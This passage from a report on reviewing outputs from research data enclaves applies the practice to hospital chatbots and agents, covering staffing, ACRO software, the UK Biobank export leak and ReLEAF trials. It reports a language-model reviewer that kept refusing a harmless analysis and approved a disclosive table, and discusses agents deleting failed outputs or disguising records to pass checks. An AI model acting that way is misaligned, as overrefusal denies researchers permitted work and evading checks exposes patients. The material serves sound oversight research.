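Practitioners call the usual arrangement of two checkers the "four eyes" model. If both check at the same time, as at OpenSAFELY, 100 requests take 200 reviews. If the second checker sees only what the first has passed, and the first refuses one request in five, 100 requests take 180 reviews. That is only 10% fewer, and researchers have to wait for two people in turn. Green and colleagues favour the sequential method, but they admit in their 2024 guide that it's unclear which is better. They think one checker is enough for program code, which shouldn't contain any results.

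FSRDC reviews requests in stages, with a different kind of reviewer at each. A local administrator checks that the documents are complete and looks for risks. A disclosure officer then reviews the request and usually makes the final decision. A review board handles requests the officer can't approve, including very large ones. The later reviewers add expertise as well as another reading, so this sequence makes better use of the extra time than two similar checkers would.

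Staff need different skills for different requests. Green and colleagues would let a junior checker clear routine requests, called runners, after basic training that need not include statistics. Repeaters and exceptions need someone who knows statistics and the data, and novel outputs need someone who also understands how research is done. Senior checkers should be willing to challenge authority and able to hold difficult conversations. The team also needs time away from checking. According to Green and Ritchie's *Output checking retreat* (2024), the organisers of the retreat behind the guide sketched an ideal team large enough for each person to check one output a day.

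A chatbot may produce few runners, the routine outputs that can be checked with simple rules. Deciding whether a paragraph about a patient's fall would identify him takes knowledge of the hospital, the town and what colleagues already know. A hospital that reviewed the answers by hand would therefore need mostly senior staff.

### What training researchers saves

OpenSAFELY publishes the commonest reasons why its checkers reject outputs:

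| Problem | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | About 30% |
| Too little context | About 25% |
| Small counts not removed | About 20% |
| Underlying data missing | About 10% |
| File type not allowed | About 10% |

A researcher could find nearly all of these mistakes with a checklist. A rejected output normally needs two more reviews when it is resubmitted, so if one request in four needs a second attempt, the checkers' workload rises by a quarter. But the researchers who made these mistakes had already completed OpenSAFELY's compulsory training, which limits how much we can expect from training alone.

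Refresher courses might help, but few enclaves require them. In a 2016 survey that Green and colleagues cite in their Eurostat report, eight of 11 centres trained researchers to check outputs for disclosure, and only one required refresher training. The Dutch enclave instead asks researchers a question about security or disclosure at log-in, and a wrong answer delays entry. Teaching need not take much staff time. In their 2024 guide, Green and colleagues consider live, interactive sessions the best way to win researchers' cooperation, but mention some evidence that self-study is enough for the disclosure rules themselves.

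An agent could correct most of the problems in the table before submitting, since rounding, removing small counts and attaching data are mechanical tasks. Context is the exception, because somebody has to understand what the figures mean. *Output checking* (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026) describes a largely manual process at the Dutch statistical office (CBS), under growing pressure from more numerous and more complex datasets. Bär and colleagues report that a new application now warns researchers about problems such as counts below 10 as they submit.

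### Who pays, and how long they wait

Some enclaves charge for checking, and others include it in a general fee or absorb the cost. The French, New Zealand and German entries below come from the Eurostat report, so they date from 2020.

| Service | What it charges for | Allowance or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| France | Time spent checking | 20 outputs free, averaging 30 minutes each |
| New Zealand | Time spent checking | Free allowance that most users never exceed; researchers can buy more |
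| Netherlands | Each request, whatever the number of files | Code exports covered by a monthly subscription |
| Germany | Access to data, at €250 a year per "statistic" | Meant to cover the full cost of user support |

Portugal, Slovenia, Australia, Eurostat and British enclaves charged nothing in 2020. The British enclaves had earlier charged a day rate unrelated to their costs. OpenSAFELY now charges £25,000 a year, an interim fee while the service works out its running costs, according to the NHS's *How to access the OpenSAFELY analytics platform*.

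Fees influence what researchers submit. Because CBS charges by the request, ELAN DCC's *Exporting data from the external environment*, a Dutch guide for researchers, advises project teams to combine their results into one request. In 2020 CBS did not charge for an output if checking it took under half an hour, which gave researchers a reason to keep requests small and tidy. CBS's *I want to submit an output with a lot of files* suggests using a uniform layout or template so that software can do part of the checking.

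Charging AI agents for checking time would work better than charging a fee per request, because an agent could put a thousand tables into one request. A hospital could give each project the French allowance, which comes to 10 hours, and bill the project's department for anything more. The bill would give the person running the agent a reason to limit what it submits.

Green and colleagues' guide explains how to set a target for response times. Suppose checkers clear 85% of requests in one day and 10% in three, while the remaining 5% need new thinking. Researchers with a request in that last group should at least get a holding reply by the third day, so the guide counts those as three days too:

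0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.3 days

The service would promise researchers a reply within three days and set itself an internal target of two, which leaves room for holidays and busy periods. It shouldn't add any further margin to the public promise. Green and colleagues say the evidence suggests that replies slow down to fill the time allowed (Parkinson's law), though they give no figures. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of arguing for more staff when a team still meets a generous public target, even if it misses its internal one.

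In 2023, ONS's average reached 15 days within six months of its advice to allow 10, which fits this account. But demand was also high, and a growing queue would have raised the average with or without the new advice. Green and colleagues would see such a queue as a sign of too few staff rather than of an unrealistic target.

Published times can also leave out part of the wait. ONS restarts the clock when it blocks a request, and OpenSAFELY's figures cover only the time until the checkers reply, which may be with a rejection. A hospital that measured only how quickly its reviewers responded could meet its target even if they sent everything back.

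### Checking less

A service can also save money by checking fewer outputs. In the Eurostat report, Green, Ritchie and Smith found no statistical office that simply checked a random sample of everybody's work. Denmark came closest, checking experienced researchers' work at random. It also required researchers to run tau-Argus, a program that tests tables for disclosure, although Green, Ritchie and Smith couldn't tell whether anyone had to prove it.

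Services that don't check outputs may make researchers responsible for the consequences. The European Central Bank asks researchers to take permanent responsibility for any harm their outputs cause, even by accident. A chatbot can't take responsibility, so the hospital or the person asking would have to.

The 2024 guide mentions a few enclaves that check at random or limit how much researchers may take out. Nobody knows how well this works, but Green and colleagues consider it sensible when money is very short. They advise a service with no checks to protect the data itself more heavily, as archives do with files for download. For a chatbot, this would mean removing names, exact dates and rare details from the letters before it can search them. Its answers would be less useful but also less risky.

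Denmark's random checks probably work partly because experienced researchers know that someone may examine any of their tables and that they could lose their access. A bad table also suggests that the researcher has misunderstood a rule, which a conversation can correct. Random checks don't deter a chatbot, but its mistakes may well have a common cause too, so one leak in a sample can lead developers to a fault that affects thousands of answers.

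### Ten thousand answers a day

Suppose staff across the hospital group ask the chatbot 10,000 questions a day. That is about as many every hour as the requests OpenSAFELY received in 16 months. If two checkers each spend 10 minutes on every answer, the daily total is

10,000 × 10 minutes × 2 = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,330 hours

If each checker works seven and a half hours a day, this takes about 440 full-time staff. If the chatbot also runs at weekends, and each checker works 220 days a year, the hospital needs about 740.

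Ten minutes may be too high an estimate for checking a short answer, since an OpenSAFELY request usually contains several files. But the checker has to find the letters the answer is based on and consider who might recognise the patient. Even with one checker per answer and one minute per check, review would take 167 hours a day, the work of 22 people, and a minute is barely enough to read the answer and open a letter.

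Sampling is much cheaper. Checking 2% of the answers, or 200 a day, with two people and 10 minutes each, takes about 67 hours, or nine staff. But suppose one answer in 1,000 leaks something about a patient. There are then 10 leaks a day, and the checkers can expect to see

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 leaks a day

If the checkers recognise every leak they read, they find one every five days, while about 49 others go unnoticed. The one they find has already reached the person who asked.

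Sampling is more useful for estimating how often the system leaks. After 30 days the checkers would have read 6,000 answers and found about six leaks, so the true rate would probably lie between one in 2,700 and one in 460. If an update made leaks 10 times as common, the sample would contain about two a day, and staff would probably notice within a couple of days. If a day's sample of 200 answers contained no leaks, it would rule out only rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 leaks, the checkers would have to read about 3,000 without finding any, which takes 15 days.

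The hospital could catch more leaks by choosing which answers to check, much as Denmark concentrates its checks on inexperienced researchers. Suppose software picked out the 200 riskiest answers each day, and half of all leaks were among them. The same nine staff would then find five leaks a day. If the system held those answers back until somebody had read them, the staff could also prevent those leaks, but 200 people a day would have to wait and the other five leaks would still get through. These results depend on how well the software sorts the answers.

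### Releases that people can review in full

There are far fewer of the other releases. The volumes and times below are guesses for a large hospital group, and each time is the total for all reviewers.

| Release | Number | Staff time for each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 4 a year | 75 hours | 6 |
| New set of tables for the chatbot | 4 a year | 15 hours | 1 |
| Ten-page report | 2 a week | 8 hours | 16 |
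| File made by an agent | 40 a week | 40 minutes | 27 |
| Chatbot answer | 70,000 a week | 20 minutes | 23,300 |

Reviewing everything except the chatbot's answers would take about 50 hours a week, which is less than two full-time jobs. The hospital would still have to train more than two people, because each release needs two reviewers and staff take leave.

Trained models are rare enough to review thoroughly, but that rarity also makes it hard to keep staff with the right skills. In the Eurostat report, Green, Ritchie and Smith describe a vicious circle in which enclaves with few requests see little return from training staff, and then limit use because they worry about the cost of checking. The 2024 guide suggests hiring outsiders for skills that an enclave needs very rarely, including machine learning. It warns against contracts that encourage checkers to process as many outputs as possible,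 because the easiest way to do that is to reject all but the best.

The estimate for reports assumes that two reviewers each spend four hours on a report of 150 sentences, or about a minute and a half per sentence. That is realistic only if the system states how many patients each sentence is based on. If the reviewers have to search a thousand letters for the evidence, two reports a week could occupy several people.

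The number of agent files is the least certain, because one user could have an agent produce 40 files in an afternoon. FSRDC handles a milder version of this problem by adding up all the output a project has released from the same sample of records, so researchers can't avoid the review board by splitting a large request into small ones. A hospital could likewise count agents' files by project and require a manager's approval once a project has used its allowance of checking time.

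People could also review just the chatbot answers that leave the hospital, provided that only staff entitled to read the letters see the other answers. If one answer in 200 goes into a public document or an email to another organisation, that is 50 answers a day to review. Two checkers spending 10 minutes each on every answer would need about 17 hours a day in total, the work of two or three people.

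## How human checking goes wrong

Even if two or three people read every answer before it leaves the hospital, they will let some disclosures through and hold back some harmless text. Checkers at enclaves have made both mistakes for about 20 years, and the 2024 guide by Green and colleagues describes the recurring ones. Several start with what the requester submits.

### Files that show too little or too much

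The first question in Ritchie's flowchart for checkers, the Decision Tree of Doom, is whether the checker knows what she is looking at. If the researcher hasn't supplied enough information, she rejects the file and explains what is missing. If the method is merely new to her, she should ask a colleague or the researcher, who will usually be glad to talk about it. The worst response is to pretend to understand and approve the file. Services try to prevent this confusion by asking for explanations in advance. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, guidance from a service that links long-running British studies, tells researchers to define variable names and acronyms. They should also explain why a small number is harmless, for example because it belongs to a correlation coefficient, since the reviewer may not know the technique.

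Some files look complete but omit the number of respondents behind each figure. Survey researchers usually publish weighted numbers, in which each respondent stands for many people. In a survey of 2,000 adults from a population of 20 million, the average respondent stands for 10,000. If a table shows 40,000 adults with a rare disease, the figure passes any threshold, although it may rest on four respondents. A checker can spot this only by noticing that the totals are far larger than the sample, and can then ask for the unweighted counts. An AI report could have the same problem if it scaled up from three letters in a sample and stated that "about 1,200 patients a year" have a complaint.

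Authors also drop rows that are empty or don't matter to their argument, and readers can sometimes work out the missing counts by subtraction. A checker can notice the omission only if she has the total or the full table. The Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland lets researchers leave a supporting table in a separate file and give its location on the request form, so the checker can read the full table without releasing it (HBS, 2026).

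Other files contain data that a checker will miss by looking only at the page. A chart saved as a vector graphic contains the exact values behind every point, and Ritchie notes that free tools can extract data even from charts in PDF files. Logs and notebooks often include intermediate results that the researcher never meant to request. HBS accepts charts only as flat files with no embedded data, and where possible it prefers to clear the counts and have the researcher draw the chart outside. Green and colleagues recommend refusing unrestricted log files and asking for the code and the wanted results separately.

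### Checkers who trust too much or refuse too much

A second checker who is overconfident in files a colleague has passed can undo much of the benefit of having two. Suppose each checker, working alone, misses one disclosive file in ten. Two working independently would miss one in 100. If the second relaxes and catches only half of what the first missed, the pair misses one in 20, five times as many. Separate votes prevent this, but they don't help when both checkers skip the same test, and many skip the one for dominance.

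Checkers may also trust the requester too much. Ritchie advises against being lenient with reliable researchers, who shouldn't need it. Deadlines add pressure, and Green and colleagues note that people use the timetables of outsiders, such as publishers, as a reason to skip checks. Reviewers of a chatbot's output would be more tempted to approve it without checking properly, because they might see a leak only once every few days and would be used to approving by then.

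The opposite mistake is to refuse too much. If a checker releases a table that exposes somebody, she will probably get the blame, but few people notice a useful table that she blocked. Green and colleagues warn that this gives checkers a reason to over-protect, which irritates researchers and reduces the public benefit of the data. Managers find over-protection hard to detect because exceptions depend on judgement. The guide recommends warning staff about the habit and supporting their decisions when somebody complains. Ritchie adds that a checker who has wrongly refused something should release it and apologise.

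Data owners who insist on approving results themselves tend to be more defensive than the enclave, so Green and colleagues recommend giving them an advisory role and training. They also say that, on the evidence so far, output checking doesn't prevent useful research from appearing, but they don't cite that evidence. An enclave could collect some by having a second person review a sample of the outputs it refused to release. A hospital should do the same with its chatbot's refusals, because users who get no answer may stop asking.

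### Requesters who do just enough

After a rejection, the checker has to assume that the researcher is trying to fix the problem. Green and colleagues call this assumption necessary but weak, because some researchers look for the smallest change that will get the file through. Green and colleagues don't mind this, as long as the rejection explains exactly what has to change. A checker who writes only "the 2 in row three is too small" may get back a table with that cell blank and the total still in place, so the 2 can be worked out by subtraction. If the same researcher keeps failing, the guide suggests informal one-to-one training before any penalty.

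Many enclaves also check that outputs fall within the approved project, and regard this as a legal requirement. Green and colleagues found two cases where outputs didn't, and in both the subject obviously differed from the original proposal. They doubt that checkers could catch anything subtler. In a project on low pay, for instance, a researcher could defend statistics on wages, training, housing, commuting or social security as relevant. The guide recommends keeping the question about scope on the request form, since it may make some researchers stop and think. It suggests reviewing a random sample occasionally instead of checking the answers routinely, and adds that researchers stray most from their approved projects when getting a change approved is slow.

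Checkers would find it no easier to judge whether an agent's output is within scope, because the agent can connect almost any table to its task. For a chatbot, they may have no approved purpose to compare an answer with.

### Records for sale

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers and gives approved researchers worldwide access to the records, without names or other direct identifiers. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous email warned it that someone was offering such records on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The report of its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026) describes what followed.

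Until 2024 UK Biobank let most researchers download its records. It then moved new projects to an online platform and marked its own data files there as non-downloadable. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether a file of "results" contained individual records. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer such records. UK Biobank believes that in each case somebody altered the data on the platform and then exported them. In two cases, hospitals reported that the person wasn't registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank had little means of verifying these reports. The origin of the third dataset remains unclear.

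The export affected many people who had no part in it. In an *Oral statement to Parliament* on 23 April, a minister told the House of Commons that the government had asked UK Biobank to pause access until it had a technical way to stop such downloads. UK Biobank suspended its platform and emailed more than 28,000 researchers, some of whom later said their thesis deadlines were threatened. It banned the institutions involved and wrote to about 425,000 participants, of whom 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. Nobody is known to have bought the data, and UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help.

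This failure happened because nobody checked the files before they left, not because a checker made a mistake. Almost any reviewer would have noticed a table with one row per participant. UK Biobank had described its controls in terms of the Five Safes, but it took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications, which happens later. The case therefore supports Green and Ritchie's complaint about organisations that treat the framework as a label.

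UK Biobank estimated that manual review would need more than 80 full-time staff, which helps to explain the gap. It was also already buying an automated system, due in early 2027. UK Biobank first responded by announcing, in *A message to our participants*, a strict limit on file size and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit would stop somebody from taking the whole dataset in one file, but not from taking a few people's records. The committee then decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank had some form of output checking, manual at first.

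Reopening took much longer than the few weeks UK Biobank first expected. On 22 October, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening.

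### Releases outside any enclave

Other well-known leaks involved no enclave, so they aren't evidence of how well output checkers work. Some researchers who had legitimately downloaded UK Biobank data accidentally included it when they published their code, as journals asked. Exposed files covered more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. A reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using the month and year of birth and the details of a major operation that the volunteer had supplied.

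UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check code before publishing it, and daily automated searches of public code sites. These measures can't recall copies that others have already made. According to the oversight committee, about 700 institutions had also failed to confirm that they had deleted their downloaded data.

In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland made a simpler mistake when it answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet whose hidden worksheet listed the surnames and initials of about 9,500 officers and staff. The data protection regulator later fined the force £750,000. Enclave rules on file types are meant to prevent this kind of release, and an agent that produces spreadsheets for a hospital could easily make the same mistake.

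If an enclave's own checker releases something by mistake, Ritchie advises contacting the researcher at once and trying to prevent further circulation, though this may not be possible. The manager then has to find out whether one person made a single mistake or several people share a misunderstanding. An enclave at least knows who has the file, whereas a hospital would need to record who received each chatbot answer in order to contact them.

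### How often checkers miss something

The 2024 guide gives no figure for how often checkers miss a disclosure or how often two checkers disagree. Green and Ritchie write that the retreat before the guide was meant to produce shared metrics, but the guide reports little evidence or agreement on how to develop useful ones. It lists nearly 30 candidates, including refusals, revisions, time spent, and the number of outputs that one checker missed and another caught.

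SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) asks services to monitor the error rates of both people and software. It suggests recording incidents, or how often the first checker stops an output. The second measure reflects researchers' mistakes as much as checkers' skill, since it falls when researchers submit better tables and also when the checker gets careless.

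Two people who vote separately can produce a better estimate. Suppose they review the same 1,000 files. One correctly identifies 40 disclosive files, the other identifies 36, and 30 files are on both lists. The second checker therefore found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If she finds 75% of all disclosive files, the total is

36 / 0.75 = 48

The two reviewers found 40 and 36 faults, 30 of them the same, so together they found 46 and missed about two. That estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same things. To test for that, a service could slip files with known faults into the queue. A hospital could do the same with answers about invented patients, and learn how good its reviewers are before a real patient is exposed. Ritchie also recommends that managers reread a selection of the previous month's released outputs. This would also give a miss rate if the second reader didn't know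 the first verdict.

### Why few breaches come to light

Enclaves report few cases where a checked result exposed someone. Checkers can take this as a sign that they do their job well, and they do catch errors. Green and colleagues cite good evidence that researchers can't be relied on to produce safe outputs, and Ritchie knows of cases where checking stopped results that shouldn't have been released.

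But most small cells would have harmed nobody if released, so catching one usually doesn't prevent a breach. Ritchie concedes that a low count would probably not lead to disclosure, and SACRO rates outputs as the least risky of the Five Safes.

Undetected breaches could also explain the good record. Someone who recognises a neighbour in a published table has no reason to tell the enclave. UK Biobank's own monitoring raised no alarm even when whole records were on sale. Suppose an enclave has released 10,000 outputs and has never heard of a breach. If readers reported only one disclosure in 100, there could have been 300 disclosures, and the enclave would still have had about a 5% chance of hearing of none.

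For ordinary research statistics, low underlying risk is probably the main reason for the enclaves' good record, because the requests come from trained people and mostly concern large groups. An AI system that writes about individual letters doesn't start from that low risk. A hospital therefore shouldn't be reassured by the enclaves' record, or by a first year without complaints about its own system.

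### The assumption that requesters are honest

Output checking is designed to catch mistakes. Ritchie's manual explicitly does not cover researchers who falsify results to get confidential data out, because a checker probably couldn't detect it and the enclave's vetting should already have kept such people out. They can disguise records as ordinary results, which careful reading is unlikely to reveal. Ritchie tells checkers who suspect bad faith to report it to the manager instead of trying to settle the matter by checking.

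Green and colleagues trust researchers to give honest reasons for exceptions, and not to falsify outputs or hide information in them. The regulator, the Health Research Authority, took a similar view after the Xianyu listings. It wrote in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* that the sellers' conduct didn't reflect that of the overwhelming majority of researchers in the UK.

The sellers' conduct nevertheless exposes a weakness in vetting. Vetting applies to a person, but people enter a platform through an account, and at least two of the exporters had borrowed one. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this incident that review before access has ethical and practical limits. In addition to vetting, they want proportionate oversight while people use the data, and institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data.

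### What can replace vetting

Vetting a requester gives a checker grounds to believe what the requester tells her and gives the enclave someone to retrain or exclude, but it does neither when the requester is an AI system. Ritchie notes that researchers normally enjoy explaining their work, so a checker should be wary of one who won't. A language model will explain anything, so the checker can't rely on reluctance as a warning sign.

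An agent also usually works through its user's account, so the logs may not show whether the researcher or the software opened a set of records. An enclave could give each agent its own account, with access to fewer records than its user has, and require the user to approve every export under their own name.

| Who makes the request | What the reviewer can't assume | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|
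| An agent working for an approved researcher | That its description of the file is accurate | Counts that the enclave's own code produces, and a researcher who answers for the release |
| A member of staff using a chatbot | That the question serves an approved purpose | Access only to records that the person may already read, and regular review of the logs |
| An anonymous member of the public | Anything about the person's identity or motives | A system that can read only material already cleared for publication |

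These substitutes protect against different things. Continuing oversight can work for staff, because the hospital can question them and withdraw their access. It does little to stop dishonest anonymous users, and a hospital that opens a chatbot to the public should expect some.

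## Using software and language models as checkers

An enclave that can't rely on a requester's description of a file can have its own software count the people behind each figure. ACRO, short for "automatic checking of research outputs", does this while researchers analyse data in Python, R or Stata. The SACRO project (the S stands for "semi-automated") developed ACRO from a Eurostat prototype and also produced a viewer where staff see the test results and decide whether to release the output. The University of the West of England led the project, OpenSAFELY designed the viewer, and both programs are free.

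### How ACRO checks a table

A researcher who wants a table types a standard command. To use ACRO, she types the same command with "acro" in front of it. ACRO intercepts the command, builds the table, and builds further tables from the same records, such as one showing how many records lie behind each cell. It then compares these with limits that the enclave has set in a configuration file. The defaults are familiar ones:

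| Test | Default |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 10 records in each cell |
| (n,k) rule | The two largest contributors may not exceed 90% of a total |
| p% rule | p = 10 |
| Regression | At least 10 more observations than estimated quantities |
| Zeros | Treated as disclosive |

The researcher sees immediately which cells failed which test. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* gives the example of a table of average grant income by year and type of grant. In one column, all six cells are based on too few records. A cell in another column has enough records and fails only the p% rule, because one large contributor makes up too much of it. A reader could not tell this from the average in the finished table.

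She can now drop the table, rework it, have ACRO blank out the failing cells, or keep the cells and ask for an exception. If she chooses blanking, ACRO recalculates the totals without the hidden records, so nobody can recover a cell from that table by subtraction. Another table that gives the true total would still expose the cell, as with the table of complaints. When she ends the session, ACRO asks for a reason for every failed output that doesn't have one. The developers give "Trust me, I'm a professor!" as an example. ACRO records whatever reason she enters, because judging reasons is the checker's job.

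The checker opens everything in the viewer, which shows failing cells in red, the test each one failed, the researcher's comments and the relevant code. ACRO doesn't cover every method, so researchers can also add files that it hasn't tested, and the viewer marks these for checking by hand. When the checker finishes, the viewer packs only the approved files for release. According to DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024), a set of slides on the project, checkers have to write a comment if they override the software's recommendation.

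A "pass" means only that an output has met the minimum tests that staff would otherwise do by hand. Some outputs get neither a pass nor a fail. For example, ACRO sends tables with negative amounts to a person, because a firm's share of a total stops making sense when one firm's loss cancels another's profit.

### Why the software has to run beside the records

Because ACRO runs while the records are still available, it can apply the dominance rules that human checkers often skip. At its default settings, the total for the ten firms, one of which accounts for 820 of the 1,000, fails both dominance tests. Access to the records also helps with survey tables. If a table reports 40,000 adults with a rare disease based on four respondents, ACRO tests the number of respondents rather than the estimate of 40,000.

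Software that read the table afterwards would need the researcher to supply the figures behind each cell, so an enclave would again have to trust her account. Other tools involve different compromises. tau-Argus, the table-testing program that Denmark requires, needs a description of every table, which suits an office that publishes the same tables each year better than a researcher who keeps changing them. The German central bank gives researchers special commands that they have to learn and run after each analysis. DataSHIELD, a system for analysing data that researchers never see, offers only a restricted set of commands and applies fixed rules. Some of those rules are looser than usual practice, because they allow maxima and minima and don't hide zeros.

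ACRO runs beside the records, but that doesn't solve differencing. The two averages that reveal the highest earner's £300,000 would both pass its tests, because it examines one command at a time. Its developers say they left differencing out partly for that reason and partly because enclaves' own rules for it are often unclear. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's 2023 final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, calls differencing a major headache for which no enclave has a satisfactory solution. The developers have since been working on a way to flag possible differencing among the outputs of a single session.

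ACRO also applies its threshold to the number of rows, so somebody has to reduce a hospital's letters to one row per patient before using ACRO. It could then do the counting when a language model has recorded a yes or no for each patient.

Agents that write code could use ACRO much as researchers do, with three changes. First, the enclave should let an agent export only the results of ACRO versions of commands, because an agent can forget the prefix, as researchers can. Second, it should switch on blanking, which is off by default, so that the agent never receives the small cells and can't repeat them later in text. Third, it should log the outputs an agent deletes. Researchers can delete failed outputs before submitting, which is sensible for a person tidying up, but if an agent has deleted many failed versions of a table, the checker should know to look closely at the version it submits.

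### Three years of trials

The first comparison with human checkers came from Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish enclave for health data. Its staff took past projects, with their code and the files that researchers had asked to release, and ran them through ACRO. They tested it both as researchers and as checkers. In their case study for the final report, they concluded that it "met the accuracy of a human output checker".

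That is encouraging, but hard to interpret, because the report doesn't give the number of projects or files, or say how often the software missed a disclosure or raised a false alarm. The software was compared with human checkers, who also make mistakes, so if both passed a disclosive table, the comparison would count this as agreement. The developers also had to adapt the package because Grampian restricted the use of Python in its main system. Grampian's staff asked for support for more kinds of analysis in R.

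Organisations including ONS, OpenSAFELY, HDR UK and Public Health Scotland agreed to adopt the project's consensus statement of October 2023. SACRO drew its eight principles from workshops with enclave staff and from discussions with two panels of members of the public. Enclaves should use the error rates of both people and software, which the statement asks them to monitor, to plan further automation. The other main demands are that:

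- every output from confidential data that may leave an organisation goes through some form of disclosure check
- enclaves across the UK test any system robustly, on varied data, before anyone adopts it
- each enclave chooses its own limits and its own number of human checkers
- staff get clear guidance and training.

The accompanying text says at least one person should still be involved in checking every output, but that an enclave can use one checker instead of two. It also distinguishes ACRO's fixed tests from artificial intelligence, which it says future systems might use and developers should discuss openly with the public.

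Smith and colleagues expected most British enclaves to have the software available before the end of 2025, but progress has been slower, at least in routine use. Six projects in a DARE UK programme began testing new enclave tools in early 2025, and four of them were to explore SACRO, according to DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)*. The ONS trial was meant to compare the software with the usual two manual checkers. DARE UK reported early on that the Python version worked inside the ONS enclave, while the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems. DARE UK's *VISTA* describes how a health data enclave in the East of England installed the tools and wrote training materials.

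DARE UK announced the projects' final reports in mid-2026. Its summary attributes the remaining barriers to governance, policy and coordination rather than technology alone, and gives no error rates for people or software. A further trial, at the UK Data Service, was due to run until October 2026. According to the project's page, *SOCRATES*, UK Data Service staff still check every output from their secure service by hand.

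Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* reports some mundane obstacles. The software failed for some users because their statistical programs were out of date. Others used a Stata command that recodes a variable and fits a regression in one step, which ACRO couldn't interpret, so the developers asked them to use two steps. A hospital should expect agents to use unrecognised commands too, since they may choose any of many ways to produce the same table, and each such command means more work for a person.

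### A language model as reviewer: the ReLEAF trials

ACRO can't judge whether a research question makes sense, or whether a sentence would identify a patient. A language model can at least attempt both. Ito and colleagues tried one in ReLEAF, their system of synthetic data followed by checks on real school records. The records covered seventh graders' use of an electronic textbook, with about 120 pupils in each year group. The model reviewed requests before a person did, and the team changed its role over three cycles.

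| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 graduate students | 6 researchers | 90 undergraduates |
| AI review | Compulsory verdicts from three models | Optional chatbot | Chatbot that could also answer "unsure" |
| Requests | 38, of which 8 withdrawn after AI review | 40 | 203 |
| Rejected by the human reviewer | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Time for most human reviews | Not reported | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |

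In the first cycle, three models judged each request separately, and several students admitted that they went with the majority. If three reviewers each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. Nobody measured whether the models' errors were independent. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and then three votes are little more reliable than one. All four students also said they had little confidence in their ability to assess disclosure risk, so they were poorly placed to notice a wrong verdict.

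The team therefore replaced the compulsory verdicts with a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that researchers could question. Seventeen researchers signed up for the second cycle and first tried three exercises in output checking, getting 47% of the answers right. Among the six who went on to use the system, seniority did not help, as a professor got none right and a master's student got all three. Over the next ten weeks, some participants asked for maxima, minima or a scatter plot, although the exercises had warned against them. Others had requests rejected because they left the project description as a placeholder such as "test".

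One of the six wanted to find the five weeks in which study time best separated groups of students, and report how accurately those weeks did so. The chatbot rejected the request because of small groups. The researcher discussed the risk with it and revised the code several times, but it kept refusing. The researcher then submitted the request anyway, and the human expert approved it. A more timid user might have given up a harmless analysis, and the system would have recorded only a withdrawn request.

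For the third cycle, the team wrote out the disclosure rules more fully and told the chatbot to judge technical, disclosure and validity questions separately. The human reviewer rejected three of 100 requests in the first task and 10 of 103 in the second. Few of these rejections concerned disclosure. One that did was a table comparing test scores by how regularly pupils had used the textbook. On the synthetic data it looked like this:

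| Share of weeks active | Students | Average mid-term score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 1 | hidden |
| 26–50% | 0 | hidden |
| 51–75% | 10 | 47.600 |
| 76–100% | 109 | 44.174 |

The undergraduate had developed the table with the chatbot's help, and the chatbot approved it. The human reviewer rejected it, because the same layout applied to real pupils could show that exactly one of them hardly ever opened the textbook. Hiding the score is also weak protection. If the school announced that the average for all 120 was 44.3, anybody could work out that the remaining pupil scored about 25:

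120 × 44.3 − 10 × 47.6 − 109 × 44.174 ≈ 25

ACRO's threshold would have caught the count of one. The language model was given that count but wrongly approved the output, apparently because the scores were hidden. A few lines of ordinary code can perform this kind of test without error.

The faster reviews in the third cycle are a limited guide to how long reviews would take elsewhere. The team had decided not to read the code closely if the output was clear from its labels. This assumes that nobody disguises individual records under false labels, which may be reasonable for a class of undergraduates but not for anonymous users. The undergraduates' requests were probably also simpler than the researchers'. Review time showed no clear relation to the length and complexity of the code, and Ito and colleagues suspect that it depends on how hard the analysis is to understand. If they are right,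 a hospital can't predict its reviewers' workload from the size of an agent's files.

ReLEAF can't show how often a language model makes mistakes as a reviewer. The only human reviewer was one of the paper's authors, an expert in disclosure control, so "wrong" means that the model disagreed with that person. The team didn't count the chatbot's errors, so the two described here don't give an error rate. The chatbot's help in writing the requests may partly explain a low rejection rate. The model worked from a general prompt, without examples of good and bad decisions, and a better-prepared one might do better. Ito and colleagues conclude that AI should help people understand the rules and leave decisions to a person.

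### How accurate a language model would have to be

Other researchers are building tests of how language models handle private information. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) examines how well models keep to limits on how much detail they may disclose. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) measures the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and it checks its own test cases in two steps that suit release review. A program first verifies exact properties, such as whether two versions of a case are identical except for the secret. Three language models from different companies then judge questions of meaning, without seeing each other's conclusions.

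A hospital would still need figures for its own letters and its own chatbot, because a small difference in accuracy changes the workload enormously. With 10,000 answers a day, of which 10 leak something, imagine a language model that flags 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. Each day it would flag

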